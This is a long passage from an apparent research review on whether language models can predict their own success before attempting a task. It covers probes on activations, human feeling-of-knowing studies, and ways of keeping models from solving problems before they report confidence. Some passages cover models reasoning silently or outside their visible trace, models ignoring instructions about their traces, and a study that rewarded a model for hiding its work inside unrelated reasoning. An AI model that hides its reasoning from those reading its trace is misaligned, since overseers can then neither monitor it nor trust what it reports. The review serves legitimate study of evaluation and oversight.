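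Users of most commercial models can't access the activations, so they can't run a probe. Xi and colleagues therefore replaced the stated confidence in Qwen's traces with the probe's scores and trained the base version of the model on the edited text. In one trace, Qwen named York as the first British city to be European City of Culture, with 85% confidence. The right answer was Glasgow, and the edit lowered the confidence to 66%. After training, the average ECE of stated confidence on the three datasets other than TriviaQA was 0.113, compared with 0.542 for the original model. Training on the model's success rates instead of the probe's scores gave an average ECE of 0.227.

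This weakens the case for giving up on stated confidence, since training made it much better calibrated. But the model still states its confidence after working on the problem. The probe's scores also come afterward, even though they don't require asking the model, because all seven probe positions that Xi and colleagues considered follow the reasoning trace.

Since the probe mainly identified which questions the model knew, much of its information might have been available before the attempt. Testing this would require a probe at the end of the question. Kumaran trained such a probe in Gemma 4, and it predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.53, barely better than chance.

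## Can anyone judge their chances without trying? Evidence from people and from models

Asking a model for its confidence in advance makes sense only if it can judge its chances before trying to solve the problem. If it can't, an evaluator who prevents the attempt has nothing left to measure. Psychologists have studied the same question in people since the 1960s as the "feeling of knowing", the sense that one has an answer in memory, whether or not one can recall it.

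One early idea was that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an answer is in memory. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares this monitor to a disk directory, which lists a computer's files without opening them. Such a monitor would save people from searching for things they never learned, much as Barkan and colleagues want a model to judge a task before putting effort into it. Alternatively, people may have no such list and must infer from other clues whether they know the answer.

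### A choice made in 850 milliseconds

Reder and Ritter (1992), in *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, tested whether people can judge if they know an answer before they recall it. Participants practised unfamiliar arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, gradually memorising some of the answers. Each time a problem appeared, they had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. This limit was intended to be too short for them to retrieve the answer before choosing. They then had 1.4 seconds to start answering if they chose retrieval, or 20 seconds if they chose calculation. Correct answers retrieved in time earned the largest rewards.

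People who chose to retrieve an answer usually could, and those who chose to calculate usually couldn't have. But when Reder and Ritter separately varied how often people saw whole problems and how often they saw the parts, the choices followed familiarity with the parts more closely than knowledge of the answer. Some problems combined familiar numbers with a different operator. For example, someone who had practised 23 × 27 might see 23 + 27. People were just as likely to think they knew the answers to these problems as to the originals.

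Perhaps those people mistook the new problem for the old one and began to recall the old answer, in which case they were still judging by retrieval. Schunn, Reder and colleagues tested this in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (1997). Twenty-five participants worked on multiplication problems and on problems with an invented operator, #, for which 52 # 34 equals 44. A quarter of the trials used problems that participants rarely had to answer. On five of every seven appearances of each of these problems, the screen went blank as soon as the participant chose between retrieval and calculation. The problems therefore became familiar, but participants got little practice answering them.

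If people judge by starting to recall an answer, they should seldom choose retrieval for these problems. Schunn and colleagues report that familiarity with the problem determined the choice, whether or not people could retrieve any answer, right or wrong. In a second experiment, the same was true even when people had become familiar with the problems 24 hours earlier. But the pay-offs make the choice hard to interpret as a statement of confidence. A correct retrieval earned 50 points and a correct calculation 5, so someone who could always calculate correctly would earn more on average by choosing retrieval whenever their chance of retrieving the right answer was above about 10%.

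Familiarity can mislead people in ordinary memory tasks too. Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992), in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, had people learn pairs of words, then used the first word of each pair as a cue for the second. Having people generate the second word instead of reading it improved recall but didn't affect their feeling of knowing. Showing them the cue beforehand in an unrelated task raised their feeling of knowing without improving recall. In another experiment, which used general-knowledge questions, earlier exposure to either the cue or the answer raised the feeling of knowing.

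So people can judge whether they know an answer before they retrieve it, and often judge well, but they do it largely by recognising the question. In these experiments, people judged whether an answer was in memory, which is a narrower question than whether they could work it out. They did not have to predict whether they would get a calculation right, which is closer to what an evaluator asks about a mathematics or coding problem.

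### A feeling that comes from searching

Koriat thinks the feeling of knowing comes from trying to remember. When people search for an answer, fragments and associations come to mind, and the feeling is stronger when more of them come and when they come more easily. As he puts it, "If nothing comes to mind now, nothing will come to mind tomorrow." People can't directly tell whether the fragments are correct, so wrong ones should strengthen the feeling too.

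He tested this with 30 students and 40 meaningless strings of four consonants. Each string appeared for one second, and the students then spent 18 seconds on a distracting colour-naming task. They reported as many letters as they could remember, earning a point for each correct letter but nothing if any letter was wrong. They then rated their chance of picking out the string from eight options, and tried to pick it.

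| Letters reported, right or wrong | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average stated chance | 17.9% | 20.8% | 40.1% | 63.7% | 87.6% |
| Picked the right string | 11.6% | 53.2% | 51.2% | 69.7% | 90.0% |

Wrong letters strengthened the feeling. Among responses with the same number of correct letters, those with more wrong letters had higher ratings in 19 of 20 comparisons and lower recognition in 15 of 19. In two trials, students reported four wrong letters, which were the whole string from the previous trial, and their ratings averaged 90%.

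The ratings nevertheless predicted recognition fairly well. Koriat split each student's ratings into high and low and used gamma, a correlation based on pairs, to measure how well they agreed with the results. Gamma averaged 0.55, so in about 78% of the pairs that differed in both rating and recognition, the student recognised the string with the higher rating. Koriat argues that the amount that came to mind was usually a good guide because 88.8% of the reported letters were correct.

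This wouldn't work on questions that tend to bring wrong answers to mind. In two earlier studies, Koriat had people match English antonyms with antonyms in unrelated languages. On items that most people got right, confidence was higher for the right answers, but on items that most people got wrong, confidence was higher for the wrong answers. The probe that Xi and colleagues trained had a similar weakness, since it gave high probabilities to answers that a model consistently got wrong.

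If Koriat is right, people often judge their chances in advance by making a brief attempt. He writes that when people are asked only for a feeling of knowing about something hard to remember, they normally search for it and see what happens. His experiment doesn't test that claim, because it required everyone to try to recall the letters before giving a rating. It shows that people use the results of an attempt they have made, but they might have judged in another way if they hadn't been asked to recall anything.

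Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001), in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, later proposed a model in which both accounts are right at different times. Familiarity with the question affects the feeling of knowing early on. The results of a memory search affect it later, and only if the question seemed familiar enough to prompt a search. That would explain why Reder and Ritter's participants, who had less than a second to decide, relied on how the problem looked. It also means that people given more time to judge carefully are more likely to attempt the problem while judging.

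### The delayed-judgment dispute

Psychologists also encountered contamination when they studied judgments of learning, which are people's predictions of how well they will remember what they have studied. Nelson and Dunlosky (1991) had people study pairs of words and predict whether they would later recall the second word when shown the first. Predictions made after a short delay were much more accurate than those made immediately after studying the pair.

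Spellman and Bjork (1992) argued that a delayed judgment is itself a retrieval attempt. They were responding to the interpretation that people monitor their memories well after a short delay. On seeing the first word, people try to recall the second, and they predict that they will remember it later only if they can recall it now. Recalling the word also strengthens the memory, which makes the predicted success more likely. Evaluating a reasoning model raises a similar problem, because the model may solve the question before it reports its confidence.

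Nelson, Narens and Dunlosky (2004) responded with a method in which people try to recall the answer before every judgment and researchers record what they produce. Researchers can then analyze judgments that followed successful recall separately from those that followed failed recall. If people can still tell which of the answers they failed to recall they will recall later, their accuracy can't come only from noticing whether the first attempt succeeded. Every judgment still follows an attempt, but researchers can see what the attempt contributed.

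### Asking models before they answer

Kale borrows two terms from this research, calling confidence before answering a "feeling of knowing" and confidence in a finished answer a "judgement of learning". The second label is misleading, because a judgement of learning predicts future memory, whereas the models in Kale's study were assessing an answer they had already given.

The study tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on factual, logical and mathematical questions. The advance prompt included the instruction "DO NOT solve the problem". The model was to think briefly about how complex the reasoning was, how many steps it would take and how it might fail, and then reply with only a percentage. It then received the problem again and answered it. In response to a third prompt, it estimated the chance that its answer was correct.

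On average, the two commercial models' advance confidence had an AUROC of 0.61 on factual questions, 0.61 on mathematics and 0.73 on logic. The averages hide a large difference between the models:

| | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | ECE, before | ECE, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, factual | 0.57 | 0.61 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| GPT-5.4, logic | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| GPT-5.4, mathematics | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
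| Claude Sonnet 4.6, factual | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, logic | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, mathematics | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.11 |

Before answering, Claude could not tell which mathematics problems it would get right, but afterwards it could tell fairly well which ones it had. GPT-5.4 was nearly as good before answering as after. Kale describes confidence after answering as consistently better, but Claude's AUROC on logic fell from 0.77 to 0.70. Most of the AUROC differences in the table could be noise, since the standard deviations across repeated runs were 0.05 to 0.09. The open models improved more consistently. Their AUROC rose after answering in all 15 combinations of model and subject, though never by more than 0.08.

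Kale doesn't say whether the commercial models had thinking on when they gave their advance confidence. They ran at a temperature of zero, with the other settings at their defaults. If thinking was on, they could have ignored the instruction and solved the problem in the trace. Claude's results on the mathematics problems are some indirect evidence that it didn't do this. Its advance confidence was no better than chance, and it should have been about as good as its later confidence if Claude had solved the problems first. GPT-5.4's results don't show whether it forecast well without solving anything or solved the problems both times.

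It is clearer that the open models judged their chances without a long attempt at the problem, because Kale limited their confidence replies to 32 tokens, enough for a short calculation but not for a long trace. Under this limit, the AUROC of their advance confidence averaged 0.61 on factual questions, 0.59 on mathematics and 0.56 on logic. Their stated confidence was therefore a weak predictor of whether they would answer correctly.

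### Activations before the first word

A model may have more information in advance than it reports. To test this, Kale trained linear probes on the open models' activations at the end of the confidence prompt, before the models had generated any text, so no written attempt could have influenced the activations. The value head that gave P(IK) in 2022 worked at a similar point, but Kale's probes left the models unchanged.

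The table gives the average AUROC for the five open models. The "distilled" predictor is a variant that Kale proposes.

| | Factual | Logic | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, before answering | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Probe, before answering | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Distilled predictor, before answering | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Stated confidence, after answering | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
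| Probe, after answering | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.67 |

The probe that read the model's activations before it answered predicted success better than the confidence the model stated afterwards, though only slightly better on mathematics. This is the best evidence here that an evaluator has something to measure in advance. Kale cites two earlier studies, by Cencerrado and colleagues and by Lugoloobi and colleagues, in which linear probes also predicted success before the model answered.

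Kumaran's probe at the end of the question did worse, barely beating chance. But his probe for correctness *after* answering was not very accurate either, so correctness on his questions may have been harder to predict at any stage. Kale also tried probes at several layers of each model and kept the one best calibrated on a validation set.

Kale's distilled predictor reads the same early activations but learns from a different target. Kale first trains a probe on the activations after answering, which gives each question a probability *t* of having been answered correctly. A second predictor then learns to estimate that probability from the activations before answering, by minimising

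$$\sum_i (\hat{c}_i - t_i)^2$$

where *ĉ* is its estimate. From the averages in the table, this closed 58% of the gap between the early and late probes on factual questions, 72% on logic and 53% on mathematics. (Kale's own figures for the share recovered are 66%, 59% and 32%, which don't match the printed averages and may come from averaging over the models in a different way.)

The distilled predictor uses only activations from before the attempt, so it has no information about how the attempt went. Its advantage over the ordinary early probe probably comes from its training target, since a probability is less noisy than a right-or-wrong grade on a single answer. Part of the apparent gap between confidence before and after answering may therefore reflect the difficulty of training a good forecaster rather than a lack of information before the attempt.

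However, these probes had a large advantage over the models. They were trained on about 1,000 questions with marked answers, whereas the models had to state their confidence without that training. A predictor trained on some datasets still worked on another dataset in the same subject, but when Kale trained it on one subject and tested it on another, the results were inconsistent. This suggests that the predictor had learned subject-specific signs of difficulty, which may provide little evidence about the model itself.

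### Deciding whether to think

Someone running a reasoning model could use an advance judgment of its chances to skip the long trace on problems the model can solve without it. In *The Zero-Step Thinking*, Tan, He and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of making this decision before any thinking, using three DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models. To turn thinking off, they gave the model a trace that was either empty or held a stock sentence saying it had finished thinking. Each method had to decide from the question and this ready-made trace whether the model should answer immediately or think first.

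Their results for the 7-billion-parameter model on the science questions of GPQA Diamond are the most informative, because thinking makes such a difference there. The model got 47.5% right with thinking and 19.2% without. If a method skips thinking on a share *s* of the questions chosen at random, the expected accuracy is

$$(1-s) \times 47.5\% + s \times 19.2\%$$

A method that can predict the chances of success in advance should do better than this. The last column of the table shows the formula's results for four of the methods.

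| How the method decides | Thinking skipped | Accuracy | Accuracy if skipped at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model says whether it needs to reason | 20.7% | 38.9% | 41.6% |
| The model states its confidence | 54.5% | 29.3% | 32.1% |
| A probe reads the activations | 6.6% | 47.0% | 45.6% |
| Entropy of a trial answer | 26.8% | 48.0% | 39.9% |

Both methods that relied on the model's own statement did slightly worse than random choice, but the differences were only five or six questions and could be due to chance. The probe did slightly better than random, but it skipped thinking so rarely that there was little to gain. Only the entropy method clearly succeeded, skipping thinking on over a quarter of the questions with no loss of accuracy.

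That method makes the model try to answer. A prompt draws out an immediate trial answer, and the model skips the reasoning trace if the average entropy of that answer's tokens is low. This resembles Koriat's account of people, who search quickly and judge by what comes up. The trial answer took far less computation than a full trace, but an evaluator who wanted confidence without any attempt would have to exclude it.

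Tan and colleagues conclude that methods using a model's internal information generally do better than prompts, but that none is reliable across models and tests. We can learn little from their largest model about choosing when to think, because it was about as accurate without thinking as with it. On GPQA Diamond, it also wrote nearly as much without thinking (6,576 tokens on average) as with it (6,690), so it probably reasoned in the visible reply.

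### A game about what the player knows

Preventing a model from writing a reasoning trace might also prevent it from judging its chances. In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling*, Ackerman (2026) tested 28 models on a text-based game in which the model is a player in a room with several containers. The text describes people moving objects and walking in and out, then says who will have to name the contents of one container. A correct answer earns that person's team a point. Before that person answers, the player can pass without penalty or give up half a point to ask or tell someone what is in the container.

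In the self-knowledge scenarios, the player is the one who has to answer. If the player was in the room for the last change, the player should pass. If the player left while others stayed, the contents may have changed, so the player should ask the teammate. Always asking or always passing would be right half the time. In other scenarios, the player has to work out in the same way whether the teammate knows the contents.

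Without a reasoning trace, no model did notably better than chance on the self-knowledge scenarios, and newer models did no better than older ones. Yet some recent models without a trace matched the ten human participants at judging what the teammate knew, so trouble tracking who had seen what does not fully explain their poor self-knowledge results. When they could reason first, several recent models also reached human level on the self-knowledge scenarios.

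The game shows that a model may need to write something down to work out what it knows, even when the prompt contains all the facts. It isn't evidence about whether a model can tell which problems it can solve, because the "self" in the game is a character in a story, and what that character knows depends on events the prompt describes.

Setting the reasoning budget to zero keeps a model from solving the problem before it forecasts, but it may also make the forecast worse. The coding models that Barkan and colleagues tested with reasoning off still mostly forecast better than chance, so a model doesn't always need a trace to predict whether it will succeed. But some of the weakness in their forecasts may have come from having no room to think about their own abilities. Ackerman found that models often used the trace to copy out the relevant parts of the scenario before deciding. A model facing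 a coding task might likewise use the trace to list what the task requires and where the model tends to go wrong, which it couldn't do with reasoning off.

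## Can a model be kept from solving the problem?

Setting the reasoning budget to zero may make a model worse at judging its chances of success, so it is only worth doing if it stops the model from solving the problem. Evaluators can also use weaker and stronger remedies, but each leaves the model some way to reach the answer.

The weakest way to keep a model from solving the problem is to tell it not to, as both Barkan's and Kale's prompts did. This works only if the model follows the instruction in its reasoning trace. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) cites a finding by Yueh-Han and colleagues that models readily follow instructions about their final replies but mostly fail to follow those about their traces.

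If a model is asked for only a confidence number and complies, its reply will contain no working, but it can still solve the problem in its reasoning trace. Capping the reply's length, as with Kale's 32-token limit, mostly enforces the number-only instruction.

A low reasoning budget keeps a model from working through long solutions, but many problems need very little reasoning. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) gave R1-Distill-Qwen-32B only 700 tokens per problem on AMC 2023, a school mathematics competition, and made it answer when the tokens ran out, yet it still scored 28.9%.

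Turning thinking off removes the trace, but the model can still solve the problem in its reply. In another condition, the same researchers supplied a ready-made trace, as Tan and colleagues did, so the model would skip its own. The model instead wrote out its solution in the reply and scored 51.3% with the same 700 tokens. On a set of coding problems, skipping the trace barely shortened the output.

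### Working that moves into the reply

*Thinking Inertia*, published in October 2026, measured how often models do this. The researchers tested three sizes of Qwen3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on yes/no, multiple-choice and open-ended questions. The open-ended questions were mathematics problems from GSM8K and the harder MATH set. There were six modes:

- thinking on
- thinking off
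- thinking off, with an instruction to think step by step
- thinking off, with a short lead-in allowed but no explanation
- thinking off, with a strict instruction to answer "directly without any reasoning"
- thinking off, with a reply that the researchers had already begun

They measured how many responses contained only the answer, how closely any other text related to the question, and how many responses contained a step of reasoning, such as a calculation. GPT-5.5 judged whether each response contained a reasoning step, and five human annotators agreed with it on 98.8% of their judgments in a sample of 600 responses.

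| Responses with visible reasoning | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 5.2% | 45.6% | 99.7% |
| Thinking off, strict instruction | 0.1% | 5.4% | 62.0% |

These figures pool all the responses, most of them from the two smaller Qwen models, but larger models also reasoned in their replies. With thinking off, DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 99.9% of its open-ended responses.

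The answer format affected how often the model reasoned visibly, even when the underlying problem stayed the same. When the researchers turned multiple-choice questions with numerical answers into yes/no questions about a proposed answer, Qwen3-32B's rate of visible reasoning fell from 87% to 37%. When they removed the options instead, it rose to 90%. The rate also varied by subject. With thinking off, Qwen3-32B gave only the answer for all multiple-choice questions on sociology, but for just 3.7% of those on elementary mathematics.

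Across the five models whose thinking could be fully turned off, the strict instruction raised the share of answer-only responses to open-ended questions from near zero to roughly 40%. It also lowered accuracy by about 15 percentage points. These averages hide large differences between the models:

| Effect of the strict instruction | Answer-only, GSM8K | Accuracy change, GSM8K | Answer-only, MATH | Accuracy change, MATH |
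|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0% | +0.1 | 2.0% | +0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2% | −49.0 | 26.8% | −6.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5% | +0.9 | 1.2% | −1.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.8% | −25.1 | 60.9% | −16.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | −22.7 | 99.8% | −28.5 |

Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B almost never followed the instruction and lost little or no accuracy. The other three models followed it more often and became less accurate, which suggests they needed written working to get many of their answers right.

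All these requests were for answers, so applying the results to confidence questions is an inference. A percentage seems closer to a yes/no answer than to the solution of an equation, because a model can write a plausible percentage without calculating anything. Visible working should therefore be fairly rare when thinking is off and the prompt asks for only a number. But a prompt that encourages careful thought could make it more common. With thinking still off, the instruction "Think step by step" cut the share of Qwen3-235B's responses that contained only an answer from 98% to 14% on one set of yes/no questions.

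Turning thinking off helps even when it doesn't stop the working, because the evaluator can then see any working the model writes.

### Starting the reply for the model

The strongest of these remedies is to write the start of the reply and have the model continue it. If the reply already begins "My chance of success is", the model should write the number next. *Thinking Inertia* tested this on the four open models (the three Qwen3 sizes and DeepSeek-V4-Flash), starting the reply with "The answer is" and an open box for the answer.

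| Average accuracy, four models | Yes/no | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 83.9% | 77.7% | 83.8% |
| Thinking off, reply already begun | 74.7% | 59.9% | 32.8% |

Only about 6% of the open-ended responses had no usable answer in the box, so formatting errors explain little of the drop. The models apparently needed to write out their working for most of the open-ended problems they could solve.

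A model can still work through the problem even when the evaluator writes the start of its reply. On one word problem, Qwen3-235B filled the box with the whole calculation, 170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160. Other responses gave an answer, reasoned about it and then corrected it. An evaluator can exclude the later reasoning by keeping only the first number, and can discard any reply that shows a calculation before that number.

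The template has to open the model's own reply. When the researchers put it at the end of the user's message instead, the models behaved much as they did when thinking was turned off without a template. On GSM8K, Qwen3-32B never gave just the answer and scored 93.6%.

Some leading models don't accept a pre-written start to their responses. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, could not use one with Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. According to LiteLLM, which routes requests to many developers' models, Claude Fable 5.1 rejects one with an error.

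### Solving without writing anything

A model may still solve the problem when it writes no working. To produce each token, it passes the text so far through a fixed number of layers, and each layer can build on the results of earlier ones. One pass through the layers, called a forward pass, is sometimes enough to get from a question to its answer. For example, a model might work out that 48 × 73 − 1,259 is 2,245 without writing down the intermediate product, 3,504. A long chain of dependent steps doesn't fit in one pass, but the model can get around this limit by writing a step down, because the next pass can start from the written result.

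Silent computation isn't an attempt in the sense used here, but it could still give the model an answer to judge before it states its confidence. Finding and judging an answer silently is probably harder than just giving one, because the model has to find the answer early enough in the computation to assess it. Tests of silent solving may therefore overstate how often it influences stated confidence.

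Baherwani and colleagues tested 13 models on 1,000 four-digit multiplications and 1,000 arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations, a task adapted from Ryan Greenblatt's 2025 work. They turned reasoning off, showed each model ten examples with answers but no working, and began its reply with "Answer:" where the developer allowed it. They also tried adding the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler before the answer. The table shows accuracy without and with filler for nine of the models.

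| | Reply begun for the model | Nested arithmetic | Four-digit multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | yes | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | yes | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | yes | 31.5% → 40.2% | 61.0% → 65.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | yes | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | yes | 23.4% → 22.8% | 92.0% → 95.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | yes | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |
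| Claude Opus 4.6 | no | 61.7% → 91.7% | 65.7% → 72.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | no | 23.2% → 26.2% | 33.2% → 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | no | 99.8% → 99.9% | 98.5% → 100% |

Most of these models could do most of the multiplications silently, but only GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.6 clearly solved more than half of the nested problems without filler. The results for those two models are less certain because the researchers could not write the start of the models' replies. Results obtained through developers' or hosting companies' servers may also be too high. Qwen3.5-397B, which is not in the table, scored 99.3% on multiplication through such a server but 90.6% when the researchers ran it themselves. On the nested problems, it scored 18.9% through the server and close to zero when the researchers ran it.

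The filler results show that text unrelated to a problem can help a model solve it, in some tests even when the model couldn't connect the text to the question. This may be partly because the extra tokens allow more computation. A trace that only discusses how hard a problem looks might help in the same way, so a trace with no attempt at the problem doesn't quite rule out that the model solved it silently. Baherwani and colleagues found some evidence against this. They trained Qwen3-235B with rewards that encouraged it to hide its work on one mathematics problem inside its reasoning about another, and it never learned to do so.

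Silent solving is easiest to find on questions that mainly require knowledge. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), three models without reasoning traces scored 68–95% on the multiple-choice tests MMLU and ARC with a limit of 32 output tokens. That limit allows a few words of working, so the models may not have found every answer in a single pass.

Results on school mathematics are more mixed. Under the strict instruction in *Thinking Inertia*, Qwen3-32B gave only the answer in 93% of its responses and solved 44% of the GSM8K problems. With thinking off but no such instruction, it solved 93% of the problems. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) found that models that had to answer with no reasoning steps solved about 20% of similar problems in languages including French and Chinese. It found almost no sign that models silently solved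 competition problems from AIME.

The number of dependent steps seems to be the main obstacle to solving a problem in a single forward pass. *The Depth Ceiling* (2026) tested models on planning problems that required several steps within one pass. The models discovered deeper plans than earlier work had suggested, but fell far short of the 15 or more steps that even small models can manage after training on a graded series of problems.

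### Thinking controls and hidden traces

The models an evaluator most wants to test may not allow thinking to be turned off. Anthropic's documentation gave these options for the Claude models in late 2026:

| Can a developer turn thinking off? | Claude models |
|---|---|
| No | Opus 5.5; Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Mythos Preview, 5, 5.1 and 5.2 |
| Only before the reply, and not at the two highest effort levels | Sonnet 5.5 |
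| Yes, but not at the two highest effort levels | Opus 5; Haiku 5.5 |
| Yes | Sonnet 4.5, 4.6 and 5; Opus 4.5 to 4.8; Haiku 4.5 |

At its lowest setting, Sonnet 5.5 can still write short progress updates between tool calls, but it replies without thinking when a request has no tools.

The documentation also suggests a way around the restriction for a few models. A developer can define a tool that accepts a single number and require the model to call it. If a Claude model accepts a forced tool call, its response starts with the call and contains no thinking. This works on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but not on their 5.1 and 5.2 versions or on Opus 5.5. None of the confidence studies described above used this method.

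For *Thinking Inertia*, the researchers could set GPT-5.4's reasoning effort to "none" and disable thinking in DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3. For Gemini 3 Flash, the lowest setting they used was "minimal", which they considered nearly off. They classified none of Gemini's responses as answer-only, even on yes/no questions, probably because they also treated signs of hidden reasoning returned with the reply as reasoning.

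When the trace is hidden, its length is one of the few clues to whether the model solved the problem. Anthropic charges for every token in the trace, so the bill shows roughly how much the model wrote. But 2,000 tokens before a reply of "80%" could contain a full solution or a long comparison with similar problems. A short trace doesn't rule out a solution, because a model can solve a short sum in a single line.

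A summary of the trace is only partial evidence. If it mentions the answer, the model attempted the problem, but the summarising model could leave an attempt out, and the evaluator has no original trace to check against. Asking the model to write out its reasoning in the reply may not work either, since Anthropic warns that several of its recent models may refuse. The clearest sign is a response with no thinking block, which in the adaptive setting means that the model skipped the trace.

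### Short problems and long ones

If a model lets evaluators turn thinking off, they can prevent it from writing out an attempt at the problem by doing so and accepting only a number. Whether that number is a forecast then depends on how much work the problem needs.

A model can silently answer many factual questions and do calculations as short as a four-digit multiplication, so the evaluator can't assume that it stated its confidence on these without knowing its answer. Models also silently solve some school word problems and some arithmetic problems with five to seven steps, but fail on others.

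AIME-level competition problems and software fixes that span several files appear to be too long for a model to solve silently, so a model that has written nothing about one has to predict whether it will succeed. The same is probably true of the single functions in BigCodeBench, though none of these studies directly measured how much of such a function a model can plan silently.

The boundary may already have moved, because models newer than those in the table are in use. GPT-5.2 solved 23% of the nested arithmetic problems and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of them, although the researchers couldn't write the start of either model's reply.

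## Does the confidence reflect the model's own abilities or the difficulty of the question?

A model that has not attempted a competition problem and gives itself a 10% chance of solving it may simply have recognised that most models fail problems of this kind. Its forecast would then be accurate without reflecting any knowledge of its own abilities.

### The test of privileged access

A model has privileged access to its abilities if it has information about them that an outsider can't get. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) proposes testing for such access by checking whether a model judges its own state better than another model that sees the same prompt and output. The paper applied this test to sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. To test confidence the same way, an evaluator can show another model the question and ask whether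 the first model will get it right. If the other model predicts this equally well, the first model's forecast gives no evidence of self-knowledge, however accurate it is.

Suppose two models, A and B, answer the same 100 questions. Both get 40 easy questions right and 20 hard ones wrong. Of the other 40, A gets 20 right and B gets the other 20 right. Each model is therefore 60% accurate.

Suppose first that both models' confidence depends only on how hard the questions are. Both report 90% on the easy questions, 50% on the 40 disputed ones and 10% on the hard ones. A's 60 successes and 40 failures form 2,400 success-failure pairs. A's confidence is higher for the success in 2,000 of these pairs and tied in the other 400. Ties count as half, so its AUROC is 2,200/2,400, or 0.92. B reports the same numbers, so its confidence predicts A's success as well as A's own does.

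Now suppose each model's confidence also partly tracks which disputed questions it will get right. It states 60% on 14 of the 20 it will get right and on 6 of the 20 it will get wrong, and 40% on the other 20.

| AUROC for predicting A's success | A's confidence, all 100 | B's confidence, all 100 | A's confidence, 40 disputed | B's confidence, 40 disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both know only the difficulty | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
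| Both also have some self-knowledge | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

Self-knowledge raises A's AUROC by only 0.03 on the full set, because difficulty already explains most of the results, but by much more on the disputed questions. B gets right exactly the disputed questions that A gets wrong, so the better B's confidence predicts its own correctness, the worse it predicts A's, and B's AUROC there falls below 0.5.

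A could also pass this test by solving the problems in its trace first, since B hasn't seen A's attempts. The test is therefore informative about self-knowledge only if A makes no attempt or B sees the attempt too.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) provided the first positive evidence of privileged access, though it studied behaviour in general instead of confidence. Models had to predict a property of their own response to a prompt, such as its second character or whether it would be an even number. At first, they did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on unfamiliar datasets from 32.6% to 49.4%.

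The researchers then trained GPT-4o on the same facts about Llama 3.1 70B's behaviour that Llama had been trained on. Llama still predicted its own behaviour 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did. When further fine-tuning changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself changed to match, even though the fine-tuning included no examples of self-prediction.

The models could not write any reasoning before they predicted. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models may have simulated themselves, internally working out the response and then identifying the property they were asked to predict. For confidence, this would mean solving the problem silently and then judging the answer. Self-simulation would also explain why the models struggled to predict properties of long outputs such as stories, which they could hardly compose before giving a one-word reply. Advance forecasts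 would be most useful for such long tasks.

In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raised three objections to *Looking Inward*. The models in that study needed special training, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models can introspect. Llama and GPT-4o are very different models, so Llama may have had an advantage just because GPT-4o was a poor stand-in for it. The tasks were also unlike those that researchers use to study introspection in people.

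Song and colleagues tested 21 open models without any further training. For pairs of sentences that differed in grammar, they compared the probability a model assigned to each sentence with the model's answer when asked which was better. If a model could introspect, its answers should match its own probabilities better than they match the probabilities of a very similar model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. They found no such advantage. The more alike two models were, the better one model's answers matched the other's probabilities, and a model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than this similarity predicted. A second experiment on predicting words also found no evidence of introspection.

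This doesn't refute the earlier result, because training might create an ability that ordinary models lack. But the objection about similarity still applies, since GPT-4o and Llama are not nearly identical. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews both studies among others, calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

More recent work suggests that such training has limited benefits. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict some of it, but the training also changed their behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before. Learning about one kind of behaviour also didn't broadly help them predict others.

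### Confidence that other models share

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, applied a similar test to confidence. They gave 20 models questions from six benchmarks and had each model answer only yes or no to whether it could answer each one. On factual questions, the models largely agreed about which were hard and differed mainly in how readily they answered yes.

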